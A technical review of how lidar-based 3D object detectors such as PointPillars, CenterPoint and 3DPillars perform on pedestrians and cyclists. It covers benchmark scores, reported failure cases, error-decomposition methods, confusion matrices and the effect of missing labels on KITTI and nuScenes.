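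Some classes are much more common than others in the training data. Caesar and colleagues report that cars and adults are the most common categories in nuScenes and ambulances the rarest. The Waymo data has about 42 labelled pedestrians for every cyclist. Suppose a pedestrian and a cyclist riding straight towards the car are equally likely to produce the same handful of distant returns. A detector whose scores reflected how often each class occurs in training would give the cyclist a probability of about 2%. It would prefer the cyclist label only if a cyclist were more than 42 times as likely as a pedestrian to produce those returns. The imbalance should therefore make detectors mistake more cyclists for pedestrians than pedestrians for cyclists.

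A common remedy is to paste extra objects into the training scans. Lang and colleagues built a library of all labelled objects and their points, then added 15 cars, eight cyclists and no pedestrians to each scan because this mix gave the best results. They reported that pasting raised mAP by about 3 points. Ye and colleagues also added eight pedestrians, and left out any object that would collide with one already in the scene.

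They did not report how the mix affects confusion between the classes. Adding cyclists but no pedestrians should make the network more likely to label objects as cyclists, which may correct the imbalance or overcorrect it. Pasting adds no poles or trunks, because annotators drew no boxes around them, so the network gets many extra people and cyclists to learn from but no extra examples of the objects that resemble them.

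Lang and colleagues also turned each labelled object by up to 9° and shifted it randomly, typically by around 25 cm in each direction, including up and down. When they altered the objects more heavily, as earlier detectors had done, pedestrian detection became significantly worse. They hypothesise that pasting had already made such changes unnecessary. The vertical shifts could be another reason. After the cut, a trunk ends only half a metre above a typical person's head, and training on people shifted up or down by 25 cm makes that difference less reliable.

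### The 2018 scores and the effect of pillar size

PointPillars had the highest mAP of any published method on KITTI when it came out. Its scores are now mainly of historical interest and use the older 11-level version of AP, but they show how much the classes differed. The first three columns give 3D AP on the test set. The last gives the moderate score on the validation set, which is labelled data that researchers hold back for their own tests.

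| Class | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Moderate, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 79.1 | 75.0 | 68.3 | 78.0 |
| Cyclist | 75.8 | 59.1 | 52.9 | 66.0 |
| Pedestrian | 52.1 | 43.5 | 41.5 | 57.9 |

Occlusion alone cannot explain the low pedestrian scores. Pedestrians score 24 points below cyclists even at the easy level, which contains only fully visible people. Pedestrian scores fall 11 points between the easy and hard levels, about the same as car scores. False alarms on poles would lower the pedestrian score at every level, and so would small position errors, given the 23 cm margin for a pedestrian's box. The scores alone cannot show which of the two lowers the pedestrian score more.

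The difference between the last two columns is a reason for caution about later results, because validation scores for KITTI pedestrians may be far too optimistic. PointPillars scored 14 points lower for pedestrians on the test set than on the validation set, even though Lang and colleagues trained the test version on more scans. Ye and colleagues had an even larger pedestrian gap, with a bird's-eye-view AP of 69.8 on the validation set and 48.9 on the test set, while their car scores were almost identical on the two sets.

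Lang and colleagues also varied the width of the pillars from 12 to 28 cm. Wider pillars increased the detector's speed to up to 105 scans a second, compared with 62 in the standard version, but reduced its accuracy. Almost all the loss came from pedestrians and cyclists, while car scores stayed stable. This fits the sizes of the objects, since a car covers many pillars at either width, but a person 0.6 m wide spans five pillars at 12 cm and only about two at 28 cm. A 30 cm trunk spans about one pillar at 28 cm.

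Learned features inside each pillar can make up for part of the lost resolution. When Lang and colleagues widened the pillars from 16 to 28 cm, detectors with hand-designed features lost five to seven points of mAP, while PointPillars, which learns its features, lost less than two.

Narrow pillars need more computation, because halving the width quadruples the number of cells. Ye and colleagues give the example of an area 80 m square, which has 640,000 cells at a width of 10 cm and 40,000 at 40 cm. Their detector, HVNet, groups the points at widths of 10, 20 and 40 cm and then combines the features on coarser grids. It also has separate final layers for each class, so pedestrians and cyclists no longer share all their features. On the KITTI test set, its bird's-eye-view AP for cyclists was 71.2, compared with 62.7 for PointPillars. For pedestrians the two were practically equal, at 48.9 and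 48.6. HVNet differs from PointPillars in too many ways to credit the finer grouping alone for the improvement on cyclists.

### What newer designs change

Voxel detectors divide space by height as well as ground position, so a person's legs, torso and head fall into different cells and the network can learn how they are stacked. In *3DPillars*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps by modifying PointPillars in steps. They first split each pillar into slices 25 cm high and processed the slices from above, from the side and from the front. They then added a second stage that re-examines the area around each proposed box, and finally added information from the wider scene. The table gives the 3D AP on the KITTI validation set at the moderate difficulty level.

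| Version | Car | Cyclist | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, retrained | 78.0 | 62.7 | 53.2 |
| With height slices | 82.7 | 66.9 | 60.8 |
| With a second stage | 83.4 | 69.7 | 65.1 |
| With features from several resolutions | 85.0 | 72.3 | 67.8 |
| With scene context | 85.6 | 74.9 | 69.5 |

Height slices alone raised the pedestrian score by 7.6 points, the largest gain of any class. This is the most direct evidence that merging all heights makes people harder to detect. But the slices also required a different network, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of height, and the gain could come from better-placed boxes as well as from fewer poles mistaken for people. The caution about validation scores applies here too. Noh and colleagues report test results only for cars and cyclists, and the cyclist test score rose from 58.7 for PointPillars to 67.7 for their full design.

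The second stage corrects the position and size of a proposed box and gives it a new confidence score, so it can lower the ranking of a box around a pole. In this design it does not choose the class again, so it cannot change a cyclist label to pedestrian. It also cannot find a person for whom the first stage proposed no box.

Centre-based detectors do not use anchors. CenterPoint, the best-known example, marks the likely centres of objects on a separate map for each class, then estimates the size of the box at each centre. This design removes the gap between the matching thresholds and the dependence on preset lengths, but the returns from a head-on cyclist still resemble those from a pedestrian.

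Transformer detectors can relate features from many places at once, instead of passing information between neighbouring cells layer by layer. The added context around an object may help when the object itself produces few returns. Fully sparse detectors compute features only where there are points, without building a complete map of the ground. They can cover a large area with small cells without excessive computation, so their designers have less reason to limit pedestrian detection to 48 m.

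Noh and colleagues compare examples of all these designs on the Waymo validation set. The scores below are LEVEL_2 AP, which includes objects with as few as one lidar point.

| Detector | Design | Vehicle | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | pillars, anchors | 55.2 | 60.0 | not given |
| SECOND | voxels, anchors | 63.9 | 60.7 | 58.3 |
| CenterPoint | voxels, centres, second stage | 68.8 | 71.0 | not given |
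| CenterFormer | voxels, transformer | 69.9 | 73.1 | 71.3 |
| PillarNeXt-B | pillars, newer network | 70.3 | 74.9 | 70.6 |
| 3DPillars | sliced pillars, second stage | 70.4 | 73.1 | 70.9 |
| ScatterFormer | voxels, transformer | 73.1 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| SAFDNet | fully sparse voxels | 72.7 | 77.3 | 77.2 |

SAFDNet, published in 2024, scores 17 points higher on pedestrians and 19 points higher on cyclists than SECOND, a voxel design from 2018, compared with nine points higher on vehicles. The newer detectors use the same scanner data, so much of the early detectors' weakness on people came from their design and training.

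The table gives less support to the idea that height information is decisive. SECOND keeps height information and PointPillars merges it, yet their pedestrian scores are within a point. On the 2018 KITTI test set, PointPillars scored slightly higher for pedestrians and five points higher for cyclists. PillarNeXt-B, from 2023, still uses pillars and beats several voxel detectors on pedestrians. A strong network and good training can apparently make up for much of what pillars lose. The detectors differ in both network and training, so the table cannot isolate the effect of any one choice.

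Waymo also publishes a version of AP that gives less credit to boxes with the wrong heading. A detector needs information about the shape or movement of the body to tell which way a pedestrian is facing, so the difference between the two scores roughly measures how well it uses that information. At LEVEL_1, PointPillars' pedestrian score drops 18% when heading counts, from 68.9 to 56.6, while SAFDNet's drops 5%, from 84.7 to 80.4.

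## Failure cases that detector authors report

Many papers that introduce a detector include a few pictures of its mistakes, often with a sentence about the likely cause. Each picture shows that an error happened at least once and under what circumstances, but the authors chose it by hand and usually do not report how often such errors occur.

### Errors on KITTI, from PointPillars to 3DPillars

Lang and colleagues report that PointPillars, which uses only lidar, commonly labels pedestrians as cyclists and cyclists as pedestrians. It also easily confuses pedestrians with narrow vertical objects such as poles and tree trunks. In one of the paper's pictures, it labeled a pedestrian and a table together as a cyclist.

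Lang and colleagues say that pedestrians and cyclists are "commonly" mistaken for each other, but they don't give a rate or say which error is more frequent. They also don't explain why a person next to a table was detected as a cyclist. One possible reason is that the cyclist anchor is almost a metre longer than the pedestrian anchor, and the table could fill the extra length.

They describe the car predictions as particularly accurate. The typical errors are missing cars that are far away or partly hidden, and putting car boxes on vans and trams. Mistaking a van for a car probably matters little for driving, and KITTI's scoring doesn't count it as a false alarm. Mistaking a tram for a car is more serious, because a box of normal car length would cover only part of the tram.

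Ye and colleagues show three errors by HVNet, their detector that uses pillars of several widths. It labelled a waste bin as a pedestrian and a patch of grass as a cyclist, objects they call "very confusing when using LIDAR only". It also split a pickup truck into two cars, which they attribute to a lack of points in the middle of the truck.

In *Weakly Supervised 3D Object Detection from Lidar Point Cloud*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a detector with far fewer hand-drawn boxes than usual. For pedestrians, annotators clicked on the centre of each person in 951 scans and drew full boxes for only 515 people. The detector labelled a plant and a pole as pedestrians, and it merged two pedestrians who stood close together and were mostly out of the scanner's view. The car version gave a heavily occluded car the wrong height, labelled a large box as a vehicle, and placed inaccurate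 boxes on cars behind a hillside.

Meng and colleagues blame occlusion for the merged pedestrians, but the detector's design could also contribute. The car version has a search radius of 4 m, and when it finds two possible centres within 4 m of each other, it keeps only the one with the higher confidence. The pedestrian version has a search radius of 1 m. If the same rule applies at that distance, the detector would lose one of two people standing less than a metre apart, even with a clear view of both.

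3DPillars, the most recent of these KITTI detectors, keeps height information and checks each proposed box a second time. Noh and colleagues show that it missed a distant pedestrian and a distant cyclist, each with only a few lidar points. It also put a car box in a garden, where some shapes resembled parts of a vehicle. Their failure examples include no poles labelled as people or pedestrians labelled as cyclists, but there are too few examples to suggest that the design has eliminated these errors.

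Other authors show failures of an existing detector next to the correct output of their own. *SemanticVoxels* (Fei, Chen and colleagues, 2020) retrains PointPillars and compares it with a detector that also uses camera images. PointPillars labelled a postcard rack, a shelf and two road signs as pedestrians, and it missed severely occluded pedestrians. These comparisons have a stronger selection effect, because the authors look for scenes where the old detector fails and the new one succeeds.

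### Cases from other roads and sensors

In *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, Chen and Kuo (2026) trained CenterPoint entirely on simulated scans and tested it on real ones from roadside lidars in Los Angeles and Hannover. In the Los Angeles validation scans, two thirds of the high-confidence pedestrian boxes were on bollards, bins, sign posts, shrubs, parked bikes and similar low objects. In Hannover, more than half of the false bicycle boxes were on pedestrians.

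Both main PointPillars errors therefore also occur with a detector that uses no anchors, and with different sensors. The proportions probably don't apply to self-driving cars. The simulated streets contained no walking pedestrians and none of this clutter, so Chen and Kuo had to generate artificial pedestrians for training. Some of the Hannover "pedestrians" may have been cyclists. In one later set of scans from that site, a third of the boxes that annotators labelled "person" were the size of a bicycle with its rider.

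*FOMO-3D* (2026) shows a lidar-only detector on nuScenes missing an adult and a construction worker and detecting a bicycle that did not exist. The comparison detector, which also uses cameras, made none of these errors.

*Ghost-FWL* (2026) documents an unusual cause of false detections: laser light that reflects off glass can create "ghost" points where there is no object. PV-RCNN, a detector trained on KITTI, detected a person behind a glass wall where there was only a reflection. With the scanner's baseline processing, the detector placed pedestrian boxes on 68% of such reflections. The researchers collected the test set to study ghosts, so this rate does not indicate how often a car would encounter one.

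The table lists the errors that involve pedestrians, cyclists or objects mistaken for them.

| Source | Detector, year | Data | Object | Wrong output | Authors' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | PointPillars, 2018 | KITTI | pedestrian or cyclist | the other class | none |
| | | | pole, tree trunk | pedestrian | narrow vertical shape |
| | | | pedestrian and table | cyclist | none |
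| Ye and colleagues | HVNet, 2020 | KITTI | waste bin | pedestrian | lidar only |
| | | | grass | cyclist | lidar only |
| Meng and colleagues | weakly supervised, 2020 | KITTI | plant, pole | pedestrian | cylindrical shape |
| | | | two close pedestrians | merged | occlusion |
| Fei and colleagues | PointPillars, 2020 | KITTI | postcard rack, shelf, two road signs | pedestrian | no context in the point cloud |
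| | | | severely occluded pedestrians | no box | occlusion |
| Noh and colleagues | 3DPillars, 2025 | KITTI | distant pedestrian, distant cyclist | no box | very few points |
| *FOMO-3D* | lidar-only baseline, 2026 | nuScenes | adult, construction worker | no box | none with the picture |
| | | | not specified | bicycle | none with the picture |
| Chen and Kuo | CenterPoint, 2026 | roadside, Los Angeles | bollards, bins, sign posts, shrubs, parked bikes | pedestrian | absent from the training data |
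| | | roadside, Hannover | pedestrian | bicycle | none |
| *Ghost-FWL* | PV-RCNN, 2026 | researchers' own scans | reflection in glass | pedestrian | ghost points |

Two further cases involve networks other than standard box detectors. In *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, a network that detects people in images made from lidar data mistook a trunk and a rubbish bin for people. The thesis describes these as common types of false alarm in its test data. *Dynamic Object Aware LiDAR SLAM based on Automatic Generation of Training Data* (2021) uses a network that labels individual points instead of drawing boxes. The network labelled a trash bin as a pedestrian. It also missed two pedestrians in a cluttered group and a person leaning on a pillar that reflected the laser about as strongly as the person did.

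Only *Toward Robust LiDAR based 3D Object Detection via Density-Aware Adaptive Thresholding* (2024) reports what a vehicle did because of such an error. On roads in Seoul, PointPillars labelled a row of roadside bushes as vehicles. During autonomous driving, the software treated such false detections as vehicles moving into the car's lane, and the car stopped suddenly.

### Which errors recur

Four different detectors label bins as people in four of these sources, and detectors label poles, trunks or sign posts as people in five. The problem seems to affect many compact, upright objects that stand alone. It isn't limited to tall, thin ones, since bins are much lower than poles.

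Vegetation causes errors at least as widely, but detectors give it many different labels. Besides the cases already described, which involved a plant, shrubs, grass, a garden and bushes in Seoul, Schäfer and colleagues report three false alarms on vegetation, two as cars and one as a motorcycle. These occurred only when the team shook the roadside sensor so hard that the program could no longer filter out fixed objects. Plants vary in shape, which may be why they can resemble objects as different as pedestrians and cars.

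The reported failures also repeatedly include missed people who are distant, partly hidden or close to something else. Among the cases tabulated above, only those from Lang and colleagues and from Chen and Kuo clearly involve confusion between pedestrians and cyclists. This confusion isn't necessarily rarer than confusion with bins, because Meng and colleagues and Fei and colleagues studied pedestrians but not cyclists, and their pictures could not show the two being confused.

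The table, the split pickup truck, the glass reflection and the person on the pillar each appear once among the reported failures. These errors may still be common on the road, since authors have little reason to report an error that other papers have already shown.

The recurring cases are also less independent than they look. Five of the sources use KITTI, and most of their pictures come from the same validation set of 3,769 scans from around Karlsruhe, so two papers could show the same pole. Ye and colleagues kept every box with a confidence score of at least 0.2, and a higher threshold might have removed the boxes around the bin and the grass. Both Lang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues point out that some apparent false alarms are correct detections of objects that the annotators missed.

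### How well the explanations hold up

The authors mostly blame sparse points, the lack of colour and texture, and the lack of memory of earlier scans. A picture of a single failure isn't enough to test these explanations, because it doesn't show what the detector would have done with more points, a camera or a longer memory. A few sources include numbers that allow a partial check.

Sparse points are a plausible reason why 3DPillars missed the distant pedestrian and cyclist. A proper test would be to count how many other people with equally few returns the detector found. Misses also have other causes. *MS3D++* (2023) found that detectors applied to datasets they were not trained on sometimes missed vehicles with dense returns. Detectors trained on data from the ride-hailing company Lyft missed many parked cars, probably because Lyft's annotators had often left such cars unlabelled.

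Lidar's lack of colour and texture does not fully explain why detectors mistake objects such as bins for pedestrians. People can tell the two apart in the camera image, but that does not show that the point cloud contains too little information to do so. In Chen and Kuo's Los Angeles data, real pedestrians had about 16 points on the body and reached a height of 1.5 m, while the background objects had about five points and reached 0.86 m. A simple rule that lowered the scores of boxes with fewer than six such points, or with a top below 1.2 m, raised pedestrian AP by 2.8 points on the test set. The detector had therefore failed to use differences that were already in the lidar data. However, the rule also penalises small children and people who are partly hidden.

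The kiwifruit thesis suggests that the strength of the returns can replace some of the missing texture. It compared a network that used only distance with one that also used intensity:

| Input | People found | False alarms | People missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 642 | 101 | 77 | 86% | 89% |
| Distance and intensity | 598 | 11 | 126 | 98% | 83% |

Adding intensity as an input removed almost 90% of the false alarms but increased the number of missed people by more than half. The comparison covers only two networks in an orchard, and the trade-off might differ at another confidence threshold. PointPillars also uses reflectance and still confuses poles with people, so adding this measurement is not enough to prevent that error.

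Fei and colleagues argue that a point cloud has too little context to separate people from narrow objects, and Meng and colleagues think more context might help with occluded cars. 3DPillars has a component that adds information from the wider scene, but the detector still mistakenly detected a car in a garden. The component raised the detector's AP, so context may reduce such errors without eliminating them.

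Chen and Kuo blame some of their false alarms on the simulated training scans, which lacked street clutter that resembles road users. They added artificial clutter to the training data and included two of the resulting networks in their combined detector for Hannover. The first network raised the average precision for people by 6.2 points on validation data but only 0.9 on the test set, where the second added 0.1. Either the missing clutter was a minor cause, or the artificial objects were too unlike real ones.

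**No memory of earlier scans.** Noh and colleagues suggest that information from several scans would help identify moving people. Chen and Kuo's results support the related idea that a detector can recognise poles because they stay in place. In Hannover, 60% of the false "person" boxes were at spots where the detector predicted a person in at least half of all scans. Lowering the scores of boxes at such spots, and of boxes whose points rarely changed between scans, raised the AP for people by 4.1 points on the test set.

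A roadside sensor can learn these spots from hundreds of scans, but a moving car may pass a pole within seconds. The method may also suppress real people who stand still. In the same data, 19% of the correct detections were at spots where the detector kept predicting a person, and these could easily include a pedestrian waiting at a crossing.

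## Benchmark counts of false alarms and wrong classes

An error decomposition estimates how much boxes on poles, misplaced boxes and missed people each lower a detector's average precision (AP) over a whole test set, which pictures of failures can't show. A program sorts the errors into types, artificially corrects all errors of one type and measures how much AP rises.

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method for detectors that draw 2D boxes on camera images. Ma and colleagues adapted it to 3D boxes and called their version TIDE3D.

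### How an error decomposition works

On the street with ten pedestrians from the first section, the detector outputs nine pedestrian boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the first four are correct, the fifth is on the pole, the sixth and seventh are correct, the eighth is on a cyclist, and the ninth is correct. Of the three remaining pedestrians, the detector classifies one as a cyclist and gives the other two no box. The pedestrian AP is 64.9.

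Bolya and colleagues define a correction for each type of error. The program deletes the box on the pole. It corrects wrong classes, so the box on the cyclist leaves the pedestrian list and the mislabelled pedestrian's box joins it. It subtracts the two people without a box from the number of labelled pedestrians, because adding boxes for them would require inventing confidence scores. The table assumes that the mislabelled pedestrian's box has a lower confidence than the pole's.

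| Correction | Pedestrian AP | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | |
| Delete the box on the pole | 68.8 | 3.8 |
| Correct the two wrong classes | 75.6 | 10.6 |
| Leave out the two people without a box | 81.2 | 16.2 |
| All three | 100 | 35.1 |

The separate gains add up to only about 31 points because the errors interact. Earlier tools corrected one type after another and kept each correction in place, which exaggerates the effect of the types corrected last. Deleting the box on the pole after the other two corrections would add 5.6 points instead of 3.8. Bolya and colleagues therefore apply each correction to the original result.

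TIDE3D uses the same types and adds one for ranking. The table gives the rules for pedestrians and cyclists on KITTI, where a match requires an IoU of 0.5.

| Type | Rule | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | wrong class, IoU of at least 0.5 | change the class |
| Localization | right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | fit the box to the label |
| Classification and localization | wrong class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | delete the box |
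| Duplicate | right class and place, but a more confident box already matches the object | delete the box |
| Background | IoU below 0.1 with every labelled object | delete the box |
| Missed | labelled object with no match and no classification or localization error | leave out the label |
| Ranking | less accurate boxes have higher confidence | sort the boxes by IoU |

TIDE3D also divides localization errors into errors of position, size and heading.

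In the example, sorting by IoU moves the boxes on the pole and the cyclist to the end of the list and raises the AP to 70. The box on the pole therefore adds to both background error and ranking error. Reducing one type of error can also reduce another. When Ma and colleagues tested a better confidence score for GUPNet, a camera-based car detector, its ranking error fell from 15.1 to 10.8 points of AP. Its localization error also fell, from 69.9 to 62.8, because the well-placed boxes moved up the list.

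The boundary at an IoU of 0.1 has odd effects for objects as narrow as people. If a pedestrian's box is 0.7 m square from above, a predicted box of the same size counts as a localization error when it is 23 to 57 cm out of place. Beyond 57 cm, it counts as a background error, like a box on a pole. For benchmarks that match boxes by centre distance, TIDE3D sets the boundary at 5 m, so a pedestrian box on a pole 3 m from a labelled pedestrian would count as a localization error.

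The rules can also hide confusion between pedestrians and cyclists. If a detector centres a cyclist box of the PointPillars anchor size on a pedestrian, the overlap falls just short of the 0.5 limit. The program treats this as an error in both class and localization, deletes the box and counts the pedestrian as missed. A small reported classification error is therefore weak evidence that a detector rarely confuses the two classes.

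### Pedestrians and cyclists on KITTI

Ma and colleagues applied TIDE3D to three detectors on the KITTI validation set at the moderate difficulty level: CaDDN (camera), PV-RCNN (lidar) and MVX-Net (both). For pedestrians and cyclists, the camera detector's main problem was localization error, meaning inaccurate boxes. The lidar detector's localization error was relatively small, and background error made up "a large part" of its total error.

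Background error is the closest benchmark match to the reports of poles and trunks labelled as people. Ma and colleagues plot the size of each error in a bar chart but do not break background error down by object, so it combines poles, bins, bushes and unlabelled people.

The lidar detector's remaining localization errors came mainly from errors in box size rather than position. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because lidar measures positions accurately but captures only the surface facing the scanner. Size errors alone can make a box fail, since a correctly centred box whose length, width and height are each slightly more than a fifth too small has an IoU below 0.5.

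For cars, by contrast, PV-RCNN's largest error was localization at the usual IoU threshold of 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised its car AP at KITTI's hard level from 82.4 to 94.3, but lowering it further to 0.25 raised AP only to 94.5. So most of the AP it lost on cars came from boxes that were in roughly the right place.

Background error doesn't dominate for every lidar detector, even for pedestrians. *Geometric Refinement and Distributional Alignment for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR Detection* (2026) analyses a roadside detector that found 86% of people at an IoU threshold of 0.25. The median IoU of the matched boxes was 0.46, just below the scoring threshold of 0.5, so more than half of these correct finds counted as false alarms. Correcting one property of the boxes at a time changed the AP for people as follows:

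| Corrected property | Gain in AP |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 44 points |
| Size | 11 points |
| Heading | 2 points |
| Height above the ground | about 0 |

The researchers attribute the problem to the grid, in which a pedestrian 0.76 m wide covers only 2.4 cells. This implies cells about 32 cm wide, twice the width of a PointPillars pillar. The researchers then moved each person's box to the average position of the lidar points inside it. This raised the AP on the official test server from 3.5 to 6.5, a large relative gain but far less than the 44 points gained by using the true positions on their own data.

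*Are Dense Labels Always Necessary for 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud?* (2024) reports both kinds of error in the boxes that a detector generated as extra training labels from 2% of the KITTI data. The common error for pedestrians was inaccurate position, and the detector also mistook traffic signs and poles for pedestrians.

### Does missing colour explain the background errors?

Ma and colleagues attribute the background errors to the lack of colour in lidar data, which makes it easy to mistake objects with a similar structure for people. As an example, they reproduce a picture from an earlier paper of a tree trunk labelled as a cyclist. The picture does not show whether the detector would have labelled the trunk correctly if it had also had colour data.

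Their main evidence is that background error was a large part of the total for the lidar detector but not for the camera detector. This comparison is misleading because the gain from deleting background boxes depends on how many other errors there are. If four of the seven correct pedestrian boxes in the example (those ranked second, fourth, sixth and ninth) were 40 cm out of place, the AP would fall to 21, and deleting the same box on the pole would add 0.7 points instead of 3.8.

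Camera detectors also misplace many boxes because they estimate distance poorly. For GUPNet on cars, deleting every background box would raise AP by less than half a point, while correcting every misplaced box would raise it by more than 60 points. A small gain from deleting a camera detector's background boxes therefore doesn't show that colour prevented false alarms.

In the comparison by Kuznietsov and colleagues, TransFusion-L had fewer false alarms among its pedestrian boxes than PointPillars. Colour cannot explain this difference either, because both detectors used only lidar.

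An experiment by Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, partly supports the explanation. They discarded lidar boxes that had no camera detection nearby (a later section covers this method). AP rose from 50.2 to 58.5 for bicycles but changed only from 86.9 to 86.6 for adults. The filter may have removed some false detections of adults, but it also removes real people whom the camera detector missed, and the two effects can cancel out.

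Missing colour is thus a plausible cause of background errors, especially for bicycles, but Ma and colleagues have not shown that it is the main one. Their comparison includes a detector that uses both lidar and camera, MVX-Net, but its network also differs from PV-RCNN's, so a difference in their errors can't be attributed to the camera alone.

### Pedestrians in motorway work zones

*WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, uses a similar decomposition for roads where people work close to traffic. It covers 32 km of driving on a German motorway with long-running construction work, recorded with a 128-beam lidar and six cameras. Annotators labelled more than 12,000 frames.

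Xie and colleagues count errors instead of measuring their effect on AP. They first discard boxes below a confidence threshold, then sort the rest by their distance from labelled objects:

- A box within 2 m of an object is correct if it has the right class and a class error if it doesn't.
- An unmatched box is a localization error if there is an object of its class within 4 m.
- Any other unmatched box is a background error.
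- A labelled object without a matching box is a miss.

They also group the results by distance, in steps of 20 m up to 60 m, and by the number of lidar points, with five or fewer counting as sparse. This lets readers separate errors on nearby objects with many returns from errors on distant or hidden ones.

Under the 2 m rule, many false alarms are counted as confusion between classes. Barriers are a labelled class with about 69,000 boxes, and they line much of the route. A pedestrian box on an unlabelled post beside a barrier could count as a misclassified barrier, whereas on KITTI it would count as a background error. The background error counts in the two decompositions are therefore not comparable.

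The paper reports the following AP for each class in daylight, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error counts are in a separate supplement.

| Detector | Sensors | Pedestrian | Motorcycle, including cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | lidar | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| PETR | cameras | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| BEVFusion | lidar and cameras | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The lidar detector did far better on pedestrians than the camera detector, and adding cameras to lidar did not improve the result. If lidar's lack of colour were the main limit on detecting pedestrians, the combined detector should have scored higher than lidar alone.

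But the data contain very few people. The daylight recordings have 1,385 labeled pedestrian boxes, which belong to only 53 tracks (a track is a series of boxes that follows one person). Xie and colleagues used a tenth of the recorded segments for testing, so if the tracks are evenly spread, the pedestrian scores depend on about five people. That is enough to show that the camera detector did much worse than the other two, but not to rank those two. The night recordings have only two pedestrian tracks, and Xie and colleagues excluded them.

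The cyclist data are even weaker. The benchmark has two cyclist tracks, which Xie and colleagues merged with 17 motorcycle tracks, so it can't measure how often a detector confuses cyclists with pedestrians.

### Confusion matrices from nuScenes

A confusion matrix shows which classes a detector mixes up. Each row is a true class, each column is a predicted class, and each cell gives the share of the row's objects that the detector assigned to the column's class.

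Peri and colleagues built such matrices for 18 nuScenes classes, including several that the official benchmark merges or drops. They took each predicted box whose centre was within 2 m of a labelled object, compared the predicted class with the labelled one, and converted the counts to rates. They made separate matrices for vehicles, pedestrians and movable objects such as barriers. The detector was a version of CenterPoint with the camera filter described above, so the rates reflect camera data as well as lidar.

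Among pedestrians, the detector most often mistook the rarer kinds, such as children, construction workers and police officers, for adults. Adults are by far the most common pedestrians in the data and look much like police officers and construction workers. The errors on children may also come from the matching rule, because a child often walks within 2 m of an adult. A correct box on the adult could then also match the child and appear in the matrix as a mislabelled child.

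These matrices can't show either of the errors that Lang and colleagues described for PointPillars. nuScenes has no class for poles, and Peri and colleagues leave out every box that matches no labelled object, so they don't count a pedestrian box on an isolated pole. There is also no cell for a pedestrian detected as a bicycle, because bicycles are in the vehicle matrix and people are in the pedestrian matrix.

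Another of their tests gives an indirect indication. They calculated AP three times: by the normal rules, then without counting false alarms on related classes, and finally without counting false alarms on any other labelled class. The related classes are other kinds of pedestrian for adults and other vehicles for bicycles. These are the results for a lidar-only CenterPoint:

| Class | Normal AP | Ignoring false alarms on related classes | Ignoring false alarms on all other classes |
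|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 86.9 | 87.6 | 88.0 |
| Child | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Construction worker | 25.3 | 32.4 | 34.0 |
| Bicycle | 50.2 | 52.2 | 53.2 |

The last step raises AP by one point for bicycles and 0.4 points for adults. The bicycle figure covers bicycle boxes on people as well as those on cones, barriers and other movable objects. False alarms caused by confusion between people and bicycles therefore had little effect on this detector's AP.

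The confusion may still have been common. Wrong boxes with low confidence reduce AP only slightly, and the test leaves out the missed detection that comes with each wrong label. A pedestrian labelled as a bicycle still counts as a missed pedestrian at all three levels. The child scores, for example, stay at 0.1 because ignoring "child" boxes on adults doesn't recover the children whom the detector labels as adults or misses completely.

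### No published rate for pedestrian–cyclist confusion

There appears to be no published rate at which a car-mounted lidar detector labels pedestrians as cyclists or cyclists as pedestrians.

The available figures from roadside sensors do not measure how often a detector mislabels pedestrians or cyclists in individual scans. Chen and Kuo's figure for Hannover is a share of the false bicycle boxes, not the share of pedestrians who received one. Schäfer and colleagues, whose program mislabelled one cyclist, judged each track by its most frequent label, so a cyclist labelled a pedestrian in 40% of the scans could still count as correct. They give a scan-by-scan rate only for their test car, which the program labelled correctly in 99.6% of scans.

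Measuring the rate would not require new recordings, because the Argoverse 2 dataset labels riders separately from bicycles, unlike nuScenes, and also labels objects that resemble people. In *HD-OOD3D*, Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2024) trained CenterPoint on 15 Argoverse 2 classes, including pedestrians, bicyclists, bollards and signs, to study how detectors handle unknown objects. A confusion matrix for all these classes, with an extra row for boxes that match nothing and an extra column for missed objects, would show both PointPillars errors. Matching would need a strict distance limit so that a box on a bollard does not match a pedestrian standing next to it.

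### Correct detections that count as false alarms

Every count so far takes the annotators' labels as correct. If a detector finds a person the annotators overlooked, the benchmark counts the detection as a false alarm, and an error decomposition usually classifies it as a background error.

If the "pole" in the example were really an unlabelled eleventh pedestrian, adding the missing label would raise the AP from 65 to 72 without any change in the detector's output. Lang and colleagues noticed such cases among the apparent false alarms of PointPillars on KITTI.

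*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) measured how often labels are missing in camera images. For KITTI, annotators searched all 7,481 training images for objects of seven classes and drew new boxes. At least 11 people then judged the class of each object. The number of labelled objects rose 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348. In a separate check of 600 images, experts found that the original labels missed 41.5% of all visible objects and the new labels missed 11.6%.

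The 60% increase greatly overstates the effect on KITTI scores. Many of the added objects are in the unscored "don't care" areas, and many others are very small. Penquitt and colleagues also counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was clear to most annotators:

| Error in the original KITTI labels | All objects | Clear objects at least 40 pixels tall |
|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 22,710 (57.4%) | 961 (2.4%) |
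| Inaccurate box | 7,167 (18.1%) | 2,174 (5.5%) |
| Wrong class | 1,026 (2.6%) | 479 (1.2%) |

The percentages are relative to the number of original labels. By the stricter count, missing labels could explain only a small part of the false alarms of a detector like PointPillars. At the recall and precision Kuznietsov and colleagues measured on nuScenes, PointPillars produces about 26 false pedestrian boxes per 100 labelled pedestrians. If another 2.4 pedestrians per 100 were unlabelled and the detector found them all, they would account for about a tenth of those boxes. This is a rough estimate, because it combines two datasets and the 2.4% covers all classes. The share would be larger for a detector with fewer real false alarms.

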